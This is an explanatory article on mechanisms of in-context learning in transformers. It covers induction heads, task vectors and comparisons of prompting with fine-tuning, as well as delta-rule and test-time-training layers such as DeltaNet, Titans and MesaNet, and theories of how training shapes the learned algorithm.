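Researchers studying the internals of language models have found mechanisms of in-context learning without assuming that it works by gradient descent. The best known is the induction head. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

A transformer can complete a name that appeared earlier in the prompt by using two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next token's vector, so the vector for "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the later head finds that record and copies "Lovelace" to the output. This works even for names that never occurred in training.

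Anthropic researchers had found these heads in models with two layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) makes the broader claim that they play a major role in the in-context learning of large models, including on tasks beyond literal copying. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), tampering with the heads changes how well a model learns from its context. The survey also cautions that the full explanation covers only two-layer models without MLPs, and that larger models need more experiments in which researchers remove parts of the network.

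Induction heads are partly compatible with gradient descent. The earlier of the two heads does the same job as the copying layer in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which joins each input to its label. The later head averages earlier tokens, weighted by how well they match. If those tokens are labels, this is kernel smoothing, which is indistinguishable from a gradient step within a single layer. Evidence for gradient descent would have to come from later layers that correct the remaining errors, and copying doesn't correct errors.

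### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports that a language model often compresses all the examples in its prompt into a single vector. Its later computation then depends only on this vector and the query.

To find a task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt such as

France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Peru →

and save the internal vector at the last arrow. They then give the model "Japan →" without any examples and insert the saved vector at the same place. If the model answers "Tokyo", the vector must have told it to name the capital. It can't have contained the answer, because Japan wasn't in the original prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if the model does nearly as well with it as with the full prompt, and better than with neither.

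A task vector fits gradient descent quite well, because gradient descent also turns the examples into something that doesn't depend on the query, the trained weights. In the running example, W = 2 is a task vector with one entry. But least squares or a table of known tasks could equally produce W = 2, so finding a task vector doesn't show which method produced it.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent from zero on a linear model also produces a linear combination of the training inputs, but so does a plain average. The coefficients depend on the errors in gradient descent but not in a plain average. Measuring whether an example's coefficient falls when the other examples already predict its label would help distinguish the two.

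Other experiments have traced which attention heads carry this information. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which calls a similar object a "function vector", found that the heads with the largest causal effect in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Only some of these heads behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studied models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and also found that function vector heads and induction heads are distinct, though correlated.

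Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used a stricter intervention on Llama-3-8B. They changed the examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed a consistent relation, which lowered the model's accuracy. They then copied in part of the internal state from a run with the intact prompt. A subspace of about 70 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and all the remaining dimensions together restored none. Inserting the state for a different relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation.

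A small part of the model's state carries most of the recoverable information about the task, at least for these prompts about factual relations. Tang and colleagues say this result doesn't recover the full circuit. It also doesn't show how the model computed that state from the examples, which is the step where gradient descent would happen.

### Recognising a task and learning one

The prompt about capitals, like the earlier one with French words, mostly requires the model to recognise a task it has already learned. The Alignment Forum post makes this point about such prompts, and Dherin and colleagues mention a similar view from 2021.

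Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated this recognition from learning a new relation between inputs and labels. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, a family of models from Meta, on many classification tasks. The models did reasonably well from recognition alone, even when the prompt didn't show the correct labels. Larger models and more examples didn't improve recognition. The ability to learn a new relation appeared as models got larger, and it kept improving with more examples.

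Recognition is hard to explain as gradient descent on the examples. If someone labels film reviews at random, a model trained by gradient descent on those labels should learn to answer at random, or learn nothing. A model that still classifies the reviews correctly must be relying on what it had already learned about reviews. Shen and colleagues make a related point about prompts such as "Think step by step", which improve answers although they contain no examples for gradient descent to use.

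Learning a new mapping is a much better candidate for gradient descent, because the labels in the prompt determine the answer and more of them help, as in ordinary training. Any claim that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent should probably be limited to this part of in-context learning. Even then, improvement with more examples is not unique to gradient descent, since regression-trained transformers show that least squares and Bayesian averaging improve with more examples too.

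In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. An average score over many prompts therefore mixes two processes, and comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning on familiar tasks such as sentiment may mostly measure recognition. All six of Dai and colleagues' datasets and all four of Shen and colleagues' have this problem.

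### What carries over to new questions

More recent studies use invented facts or languages, so that the model can't recall the answers. They test how far a model can apply what it learns to questions that differ from the examples.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash new information either by finetuning or in the prompt. One dataset has statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tests the model on the reversed statement, that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities. The training text gives a name followed by a description, and the test gives the description and asks for the name.

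On the celebrity test, the model was almost always right when it had the text in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model preferred names it had seen as answers in training, regardless of the question. Prompting also did better than fine-tuning on the invented comparisons, though by a smaller margin, and much better on syllogisms.

A gradient step can explain why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to produce A when given B. Training on that sentence raises the probability of B after A, but nothing in the loss rewards the model for producing A after B. If the sentence is in the prompt, attention can use either term to retrieve the other.

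The contrast was weaker in a larger dataset with 110 categories of animals and objects, all under nonsense names. Fine-tuning then did better than chance on reversed statements, perhaps because other facts in the training text pointed to the same answer. Prompting was still better overall, but it barely helped when the text contained only one fact about a category. (The prompts for the largest datasets contained only an eighth of the documents, because long contexts made the model confuse them.)

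Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the gap. They put the training text in the model's prompt, asked the model to write down what followed from it, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset often worked better than prompting. The model could evidently draw the inferences when the text was in its prompt, but gradient steps on the original text alone hadn't taught it to draw them afterwards.

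*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient updates act more like prompts. There would be little need for this if gradient updates and prompts were already equivalent.

However, prompting doesn't always generalise better than fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages whose "sentences" are strings of symbols. For example, a grammar might let one unit of a sentence be either 3 1 or 1 2 3, and combine such units into larger ones. The researchers gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 training strings. A model passes their test if it gives correct strings a higher probability than slightly altered, incorrect ones. This is fairer than comparing losses, since the two methods give the model different inputs and weights.

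Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, although a few models came close with prompting. On related but different languages, the two did equally well. Prompting depended much more on the model and on the language's symbols, while fine-tuning worked about equally well for all of them. If prompting ran the same algorithm as fine-tuning, changing the symbols should have affected both.

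Ghosh and colleagues also found that the two methods assigned similar probabilities to the same strings while both had only partly learned the language, but that the probabilities diverged as both improved. The early similarity may just reflect that both methods start from the same pretrained model and haven't yet moved far from it.

Ghosh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues', but the tasks are very different. A model needs access to a stated fact to reverse it, and a prompt provides that access. Learning a grammar requires combining weak evidence from hundreds of strings, which repeated gradient steps do well. Ghosh and colleagues add that earlier comparisons often used unequal numbers of examples for the methods or stopped fine-tuning after one pass. Both studies' results count against the claim that learning from a prompt is a hidden form of fine-tuning,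 though neither team looked for a learning algorithm inside the model.

### What would settle the question

None of these experiments is decisive. The two latest, Ghosh and colleagues' comparison (April 2026) and Tang and colleagues' intervention (May 2026), both used open models much smaller than the leading ones.

A decisive test would need a task that the model can't recognise from its training, and an exact proposal for the inner model and its loss. Researchers could then look for the inner model's weights in the vectors at one layer, change them, and see how the later layers respond. In the running example, a gradient step at rate 0.2 takes W from 1 to 1.5. If the researchers raised W from 1 to 1.6 just before that step, gradient descent would add only 0.2, because the remaining error would be smaller. A mechanism that adds up fixed contributions from the examples would still add 0.5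 and overshoot the correct value of 2.

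## What happens when gradient steps are built into the network's layers?

Some newer network layers are built with the kind of inner model that researchers have looked for in ordinary language models. Each layer keeps a small weight matrix, updates it by a gradient step as tokens arrive, and uses it to compute the output. In models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters, such layers predict text better than plain linear attention, but they recall details from their input less reliably than standard attention. Because designers wrote the gradient steps into the code, these results show that the steps are useful but don't show that ordinary transformers learn to carry them out.

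### Fast weights

Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weight system of the early 1990s used two networks, a slow one trained by gradient descent and a fast one. For each input, the slow network produced two vectors, and the system added their outer product to the fast network's weights. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber write that others had proposed quickly changing weights in the 1980s, but that no earlier network had learned by gradient descent to compute the changes.

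If we call the two vectors a value v and a key k, the update is

W ← W + vkᵀ,

and a query q retrieves Wq. This is linear attention.

The advantage of W is that it stays the same size however long the input is. With keys and values of length 128, it holds 16,384 numbers per head. Standard attention stores a key and a value for every token, so it needs more space than W once the input exceeds 64 tokens.

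A matrix of fixed size can store only a limited number of pairs. Values don't interfere with each other if their keys are at right angles, but in 64 dimensions only 64 keys can all be at right angles. Schlag and colleagues trained linear attention with keys of length 64 to recall random pairs, and errors began to build up at around 60 pairs. Softmax attention did much better, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 pairs.

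### The delta rule

Linear attention also can't correct what it has stored. Suppose the key 1 and the value 2 appear twice, and W starts at 0. Linear attention adds their product, 2, to W each time, so W becomes 2 and then 4. The query 1 then returns 4 instead of 2.

To fix this, we can treat recall as a prediction. For the key k, the matrix returns Wk, and the right answer is v. Half the squared error is

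ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²,

and its gradient with respect to W is (Wk − v)kᵀ. One gradient step of size β therefore gives

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. It adds only the part of the value that the matrix doesn't already return. In the example, a step size of 0.5 takes W from 0 to 1, and then to 1.5, because the second error is only half as large. A third row shows what happens if the key 1 then appears with a new value, 5:

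| Pair | Linear attention | Delta rule, β = 0.5 | Delta rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2) again | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (1, 5) | 9 | 3.25 | 5 |

Linear attention is technically a gradient step too, on the loss −v · Wk. In the example this loss is −2W, which has the same slope everywhere and no minimum, so every step adds another 2. The important difference is that this loss contains no error that shrinks as recall improves.

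Schlag and colleagues built the delta rule into a network now known as DeltaNet. The layer computes a separate β between 0 and 1 for each token, so it can write some pairs strongly and skip others. Every operation is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the whole network through the updates.

They first tested it on sequences of 40 pairs with only 20 different keys, so later values often replaced earlier ones. The additive rule failed, but the delta rule learned to return the latest value. They then trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

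| Test perplexity | 40 million parameters | 90 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear attention with the delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Standard transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the update rule quite well, since the models were otherwise almost identical. The delta rule closed about two thirds of the gap to the transformer in the smaller model and a little under half in the larger one. It reduced speed only from 66,000 to 63,000 words per second.

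The difference was much larger when the memory carried over between stretches of text instead of being reset to zero. Linear attention's perplexity rose above 260, while a delta-rule model reached 29.4. A transformer that also kept information from earlier stretches reached 25.5, but its stored state was about 48 times as large as the delta-rule model's. With a state of the same size, the transformer's perplexity was 65.5.

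Correcting errors seems to matter more than having an elaborate update rule. According to the survey *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), Oja's rule, another classical update, did worse than the delta rule on some sequence tasks. The survey suggests this is because Oja's rule finds the main directions of variation in the data instead of correcting errors.

DeltaNet got little use at first because it was slow to train. Each update depends on what the matrix returns after the previous update, so a straightforward program must process the tokens one by one. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) introduced an algorithm that does this work in parallel across the sequence, which made it practical to train larger DeltaNet language models.

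### Training a model on the input

A matrix is only one possible inner model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed layers whose memory can be any model f with weights W. They call them test-time training layers, because the layer goes on training f when the full network is in use. Each token x supplies its own training example, and the loss is

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖².

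The matrices θ_K and θ_V turn the token into a key and a value, and a third matrix turns it into a query. Inside the layer, gradient descent changes only W. Training the full network changes the three matrices, the starting value of W and the rule that sets the step size, which requires differentiating through the inner gradient steps, as MAML does.

Sun and colleagues prove that this layer becomes linear attention if f is a matrix, W starts at zero, and every gradient is computed at the starting weights. In the running example, the loss is (W − 2)², and its slope at W = 0 is −4. With a learning rate of ½, the first pair adds 2 to W. The second pair adds another 2 because its gradient is also computed at W = 0.

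The opposite extreme is to recalculate the error after every token, as the delta rule does. Sun and colleagues compromised by updating the weights used for the gradients once every 16 tokens, so that the hardware could process each group in parallel. In a model with 125 million parameters, this change alone lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any of their modifications. The full sequence of modifications lowered it from 15.91 to 11.09, and 0.90 of that reduction came from copying the surrounding architecture of Mamba, a rival recurrent network. They also confirmed that the inner model was learning by measuring its loss, which fell after a single step and continued to fall relative to its starting value as the layer processed more of the text.

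They tested two versions, one with a matrix and one with a two-layer MLP, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, the matrix version performed about as well as Mamba and a transformer. With 32,000 tokens, both versions beat Mamba. Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of the transformer and the two new models kept improving.

The matrix version took 0.27 seconds per training step on Google's TPU chips, compared with 0.30 for the transformer. The MLP version used long inputs better for the same number of arithmetic operations, but moving its larger weights in and out of memory made it much slower. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an inner network can be worth the extra time.

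### Forgetting and momentum

The delta rule replaces one association at a time, so it can't quickly clear the memory when a text changes topic. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, add a factor α between 0 and 1, which the layer computes for each token:

W ← αW(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

With α = 1 the update is the delta rule, and with α near 0 it erases almost everything stored so far. Shrinking weights in this way is called weight decay in ordinary training.

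Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested how well they could find one item in a long text. One rival, Mamba2, can shrink its whole memory but uses additive updates instead of the delta rule. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
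| Number hidden in essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in essays, 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

A layer that never forgets does best when the filler text is repetitive, because such filler takes up little of the memory. Essays fill the memory with irrelevant associations, so forgetting helps. Neither mechanism is enough for recalling long identifiers. Gated DeltaNet was trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, and its score on finding numbers hidden in essays fell to 29.6% when Yang and colleagues doubled the essays' length.

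Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine forgetting with momentum and use an MLP as the memory. If M stands for the weights of this MLP, each token changes them by

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ(M)

M ← (1 − α)M + S.

Here S is the momentum, θ is the step size, η sets how much of the previous update persists, and α sets how much the layer forgets. The layer computes θ, η and α from the current token.

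Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicts a value badly. They added momentum because a surprising token may introduce a passage worth storing, even if the later tokens in it are less surprising. In the one-number example, without forgetting, a gradient step of half the error and η = 0.5 take M to 1 and then to 2. If the same pair appeared a third time, the error would be zero, but momentum would still carry M to 2.5, spoiling an association that was already correct.

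Titans combines this memory with attention in three ways. In one version, the network divides its input into segments. For each segment, it looks up related information in the memory, passes the segment and that information to an attention layer, and uses the layer's output to update the memory.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters. They report that Titans beat recurrent networks, and transformers with the same attention window, and that it found hidden facts in inputs of more than 2 million tokens more accurately than their baselines. They didn't release code with the paper. *Titans Revisited* (2025) is an independent reimplementation that had to fill in several design choices the original left unclear. It tested Titans on masked language modelling, forecasting and recommendation, none of which tests the claim about very long inputs. The memory helped,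 but Titans didn't always beat established baselines, which the reimplementers attribute to the division into segments.

### Solving the regression instead of taking one step

The delta rule corrects the error on only the latest pair, so it can introduce errors on older ones. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 2 and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value 5. Both keys have length 1, but they overlap. The delta rule with β = 1 first sets W to (2, 0). For the second key, W returns 1.2, so the error is 3.8, and correcting it changes W to (4.28, 3.04). The second key now returns 5, but the first returns 4.28 instead of 2.

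| | First key, correct value 2 | Second key, correct value 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 5 | 6.2 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 4.28 | 5 |
| Least squares on both pairs | 2 | 5 |

The delta rule would get closer to the right answer if the pairs were repeated many times, but each pair usually appears only once in a text. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a layer that finds the best matrix for all the pairs so far. The layer fits this matrix by ridge regression and can give old pairs less weight.

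The layer doesn't have to store the pairs to do this. It keeps two running sums, G = Σ vkᵀ and H = Σ kkᵀ, and its output for a query q is

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q,

where the matrix Λ sets the penalty on large weights. The first sum is what linear attention stores. The second records how the keys overlap, and its inverse corrects the query for that overlap. In the example without a penalty, G is (5, 4). The inverse of H changes the query (1, 0) to (1, −0.75), so the output is 5 × 1 − 4 × 0.75 = 2.

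Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that a stack of ordinary attention layers might compute the same kind of correction. An earlier version of the new layer updated the inverse token by token. With 400 million parameters it was already about ten times slower to train, and it became numerically unstable when it had to forget. MesaNet instead solves a separate system of equations for each query with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an initial guess step by step. The main operation in each step has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast code can run it for many tokens at once.

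With zero steps, the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting. With k steps, it needs roughly k times as much arithmetic as linear attention. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues normally used 30 steps, but when the layer stopped as soon as its answer was accurate enough, it took about 9 steps on average and predicted just as well. Most of the extra computation went to one or two heads per layer, where the condition number of H + Λ kept growing with the length of the text, making the equations harder to solve.

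The designs differ in their inner losses and optimisers, but training leaves the update rule fixed in all of them:

| Layer | Inner loss | Inner optimiser | What training sets in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Squared error on the latest pair | One gradient step | Keys, values, queries and step size |
| Test-time training | Squared error on each token's pair | Gradient descent in groups of 16 tokens | The same, plus the starting weights |
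| Gated DeltaNet | Squared error on the latest pair | One gradient step with weight decay | Keys, values, queries, step size and forgetting |
| Titans | Squared error on each token's pair, with an MLP | Gradient descent with momentum and weight decay | The same, plus momentum and some fixed memory tokens |
| MesaNet | Squared error on all pairs so far, plus a penalty | Conjugate gradient | Keys, values, queries, and how strongly to write and forget |

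Training therefore determines what a layer should learn from a text, but the method of learning is built in. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that training discovers the inner objectives but not the optimisers. In the 2023 regression experiments, by contrast, training itself found the weights that carry out a gradient step.

### How these layers compare with attention

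Results from different papers are hard to compare. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues criticise the Gated DeltaNet and Titans papers for using one learning rate for every model, which probably favours some designs over others. In their own experiments, they tuned the learning rate for each model separately, and kept the data and the rest of the architecture the same. Both they and Yang and colleagues tested recall on six sets of questions about a supplied text, with these average scores:

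| Model | Yang and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 29.8 | 37.7 |
| DeltaNet | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 30.6 | 39.5 |
| MesaNet | not tested | 41.8 |
| Transformer | 37.0 | 52.3 |

The training data differed between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. DeltaNet is clearly worse than Gated DeltaNet in the first column and slightly better in the second, so their ranking seems to depend on how they are trained. The transformer's lead is more robust. Solving the regression exactly gained only about one to two points over a single gradient step, and MesaNet was still more than ten points behind the transformer, because a better optimiser can't overcome the limited size of the matrix.

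Yang and colleagues also built hybrids that combine Gated DeltaNet with attention to the latest 2,000 tokens. The best hybrid scored 40.1 on recall, above the transformer's 37.0. But they had cut the inputs to 2,000 tokens, so the attention layers could see the whole text. The score is therefore weak evidence of what the matrix memory can recall from further back.

Scores on common-sense questions are even less informative. Gated DeltaNet averaged 55.3% on eight benchmarks and the transformer 52.3%, but six of the eight hardly test memory. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues found that a transformer able to see only four tokens at a time did almost as well as a full one on many common-sense benchmarks, including those six.

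In their language-modelling comparison, MesaNet had a lower perplexity than the other purely matrix-based designs and matched the transformer on average. The recurrent models predicted the early part of a text better than the transformer, and MesaNet kept this advantage beyond the first 512 tokens, but the transformer predicted later parts better. This is a drawback for layers whose main advantage is that they run efficiently on long texts.

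All of these models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. When von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues tested them on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the ordinary transformer failed badly, while MesaNet and Gated DeltaNet held up about equally well. A transformer limited to the latest 1,024 tokens was also competitive, so good predictions at that length don't require information from much earlier in the text.

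### Delta-rule layers since 2025

Developers of large models have also adopted the delta rule. In 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi team, which made Kimi K2, published an architecture called Kimi Linear. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Linear's Kimi Delta Attention layer refines Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole matrix by one factor, whereas the Kimi layer has a separate factor for each entry of the key. If the stored matrix is (2, 4) and the factors are 1 and 0.5, it becomes (2, 2) before the layer calculates the error. Separate factors let the layer keep some kinds of information for a long time while quickly dropping others.

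The step size β is still a single number for the whole update. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) changes another part of the delta rule, which ordinarily uses the same key to erase an old value and write the new one. The new design separates these two operations.

### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (2025) takes a broader view, treating an architecture and its optimiser as parts of one system of optimisation problems. Each problem has its own data and gradient steps, and the problems can be nested or run in parallel. In Gated DeltaNet, for example, the inner problem is to fit the matrix to the keys and values of one text, and the outer problem is to fit the remaining weights to many texts.

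On this view, the optimiser is also a learning module. Momentum is a simple example. It accumulates past gradients in the same way that linear attention with forgetting accumulates products of values and keys, so we can describe it as a small memory that learns from the gradients, while the weights learn from the data.

*Nested Learning* places ordinary transformers in the same scheme by treating their in-context learning as a non-parametric solution to a regression problem. Non-parametric here means that attention compares the query directly with the stored tokens instead of first fitting a set of weights to them, as modern recurrent layers do.

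Describing a layer as gradient descent is literally accurate for layers like DeltaNet, because their designers specified the inner loss. The the description is much weaker for components that only add things up, since any sum can count as gradient descent on a suitable linear loss. The framework would gain more support if it led to better models. A fair test would compare a design based on it with Gated DeltaNet and MesaNet at the same size and on the same data, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

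One of its aims is continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its original training. The layers with built-in gradient steps don't normally do this, because once their memory is cleared, the model typically keeps no new knowledge or skill for the next text. For this reason, *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a related memory that learns from a window of recent tokens, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training".

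## Can training and the algorithm it produces be studied as one process?

For some small transformers with one or two attention layers, trained on synthetic data, researchers can calculate from the training setup which inner learning algorithm the network will run and how that algorithm changes during training. For larger networks, researchers have experiments and a few candidate principles, which explain less.

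Training and the learning algorithm that a network acquires can be "one process" in three senses. They may have the same mathematical form, as in the dual form, which rewrites a trained linear layer as attention over its training examples. An account of training may predict which learning algorithm the network acquires. Or a single theory may explain both. A shared form is the easiest to prove but the least informative, because the equivalence also holds for networks that have learned nothing. A prediction about the acquired algorithm is a better test because it can turn out to be wrong.

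### Predicting the inner learning rate

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had proved what solution training reaches for a single head of linear attention. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe the whole course of training, including what the network computes as it trains. Every training prompt contains a new random linear function.

The network's prediction is linear in a quantity z that depends only on the prompt. With one input variable, z is the average of xy over the examples, multiplied by the query. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the average is (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so z is 15. The layer multiplies z by a number c, which is the product of a value weight and a key-query weight. These labels follow y = 2x, so the right answer is 6 and c should be 0.4. If the labels follow y = −5x instead, z is −37.5 and the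 right answer is −15, so c should still be 0.4.

Training is therefore a regression across prompts, in which each prompt supplies one value of z and one correct answer. Its solution also solves the regression within each prompt. Multiplying the average of xy by 0.4 is the same as dividing it by 2.5, the average squared input, which gives the least-squares slope, 2. Zhang, Singh and colleagues call this a duality. It is only approximate when the inputs vary between prompts, because the same value of c must be used for all of them. It also relates only the two solutions. The steps that lead to them differ, since training adjusts c thousands of times and the trained layer multiplies by it once.

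Because c is a product of two weights, the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both start near zero, both slopes are tiny, so the loss stays almost flat for a while and then drops suddenly. When all inputs have variance 1 and the starting weights are very small, the network at training time t makes the same prediction as one gradient step from zero with learning rate

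σ(t) = E / [(1 + (D + 1)/N)(E − 1) + √D/w²], where E = exp(2√D · t/τ).

Here D is the number of inputs, N the number of examples in the prompt, w the size of the starting weights, and τ a constant that sets the speed of training. With D = 4, N = 31 and w = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Training time, in units of τ | Learning rate of the inner gradient step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.003 |
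| 2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.86 |

The inner learning rate ends at N/(N + D + 1) = 31/36, the optimum that Ahn and colleagues had derived without studying training. The starting weights mostly affect how long it takes to get there. If they are a hundred times smaller, the inner learning rate takes about twice as long to reach half its final value.

In this case, an account of training does predict the inner algorithm, down to its learning rate at every moment.

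### One sudden drop or several stages

The formula applies to a layer that stores the product of its key and query matrices as a single matrix, which is common in theoretical work. Real transformers train the two matrices separately, and each head's matrices have low rank. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that this changes the course of training, even though both kinds of layer eventually reach the same solution.

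With a merged matrix, training can come to rest only at zero or at the optimum. With separate matrices of rank one, there is a resting point for every subset of the inputs' D principal directions, which makes 2ᴰ, or 16 when D is four. When the weights start small, training visits only five of these 16. It begins at zero and learns one direction at a time, in order of decreasing variance. Each new direction produces a sudden drop in the loss, followed by a plateau until the next one.

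The theory also predicts the height of each plateau. These are the values for four directions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Directions learned | Loss with 31 examples per prompt | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

In six simulated runs from different starting weights, the loss levelled off close to the predicted values. The time needed to learn a direction scales with the inverse square of its variance, so the later plateaus last longer.

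On each plateau, the network's inner algorithm is a different version of principal component regression, which fits a linear function using only the directions of greatest variance. Suppose two independent inputs have variances of 4 and 1, and a long prompt follows y = 2x₁ + 3x₂. For the query (1, 1), the network first predicts 0, then 2 after learning the first direction, and finally 5, the correct answer, after learning the second. If training stopped on the middle plateau, the network would ignore x₂ in every prompt.

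If each head's key and query matrices have a higher rank, some plateaus shrink or vanish. With eight inputs, there were eight clear plateaus at rank one, four at rank two and two at rank four. All the directions in one head share a value weight, so once learning the first direction has made that weight large, the others are learned quickly.

Softmax attention showed the same contrast in simulations with four inputs: the loss dropped once with a merged matrix and several times with separate ones. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest weights the loss decayed without plateaus. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) starts from the same equations but studies training with the Muon optimiser, and in its theory all the heads learn at the same time. Predicting the intermediate algorithms therefore requires knowing the parametrisation, starting weights and optimiser as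 well as the data.

### What training does to attention heads

Softmax makes the equations much harder to solve, but some results describe how heads specialise. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contain several regression tasks at once. They proved that, from suitable starting weights, training has three phases. First the loss falls slowly while each head begins to favour one task slightly, then it falls quickly as each head specialises in a single task, and finally the weights converge. The trained layer's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for a layer of this kind.

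*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that heads divide the work differently when each prompt contains only one regression task, splitting into a positive group, a negative group and a group whose weights shrink to zero. Training produces the opposing heads because they lower the loss. This helps to explain why von Oswald and colleagues needed two softmax heads to approximate one gradient step, and why the unwanted parts of those heads nearly cancelled.

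*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) shows how the gradient produces an induction head. Each training sequence comes from a new random Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Any information a symbol contains about earlier symbols comes through the one just before it, so neighbours share at least as much information as symbols further apart. Nichani and colleagues prove that the gradient of the first attention layer measures this shared information for every pair of positions. Its largest entries connect each symbol to the one before it, so the first layer learns to look back one position. The second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them.

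The same argument explains how a network learns to pair inputs with labels, which the gradient-descent constructions require. In a list of input-label pairs, each label depends on the input before it, but each input is independent of the label before it. A trained first layer connected every label to its own input and made none of the false pairs that a plain previous-token rule produces.

The theorem covers a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on at most one earlier symbol. Zhang, Singh and colleagues point out that the proof uses a simplified procedure that trains the layers one at a time. In the experiments, ordinary gradient descent produced the same structure.

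### How many tasks it takes to generalise

In the theories of regression above, every prompt contains a new function, so the network can't succeed by memorising functions. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made memorisation possible by training transformers only on noisy examples of a fixed set of M random linear functions with eight inputs. Each prompt had up to 16 examples.

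They compared the networks with the two predictors from the Bayesian account. The memorising predictor, a weighted average of the M training functions, has the lowest possible training loss, while ridge regression predicts best on new functions.

When trained on up to about 64 functions, an eight-layer transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new functions. With more training functions, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new functions than the memorising predictor. This happened with far fewer training functions than the memorising predictor would need to agree with ridge regression.

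Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of prompts per function. This encouraged memorisation when the number of functions was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though one would expect more prompts per function to encourage memorisation. At 32,768 functions, the standard training run already included about 3,900 prompts for each function.

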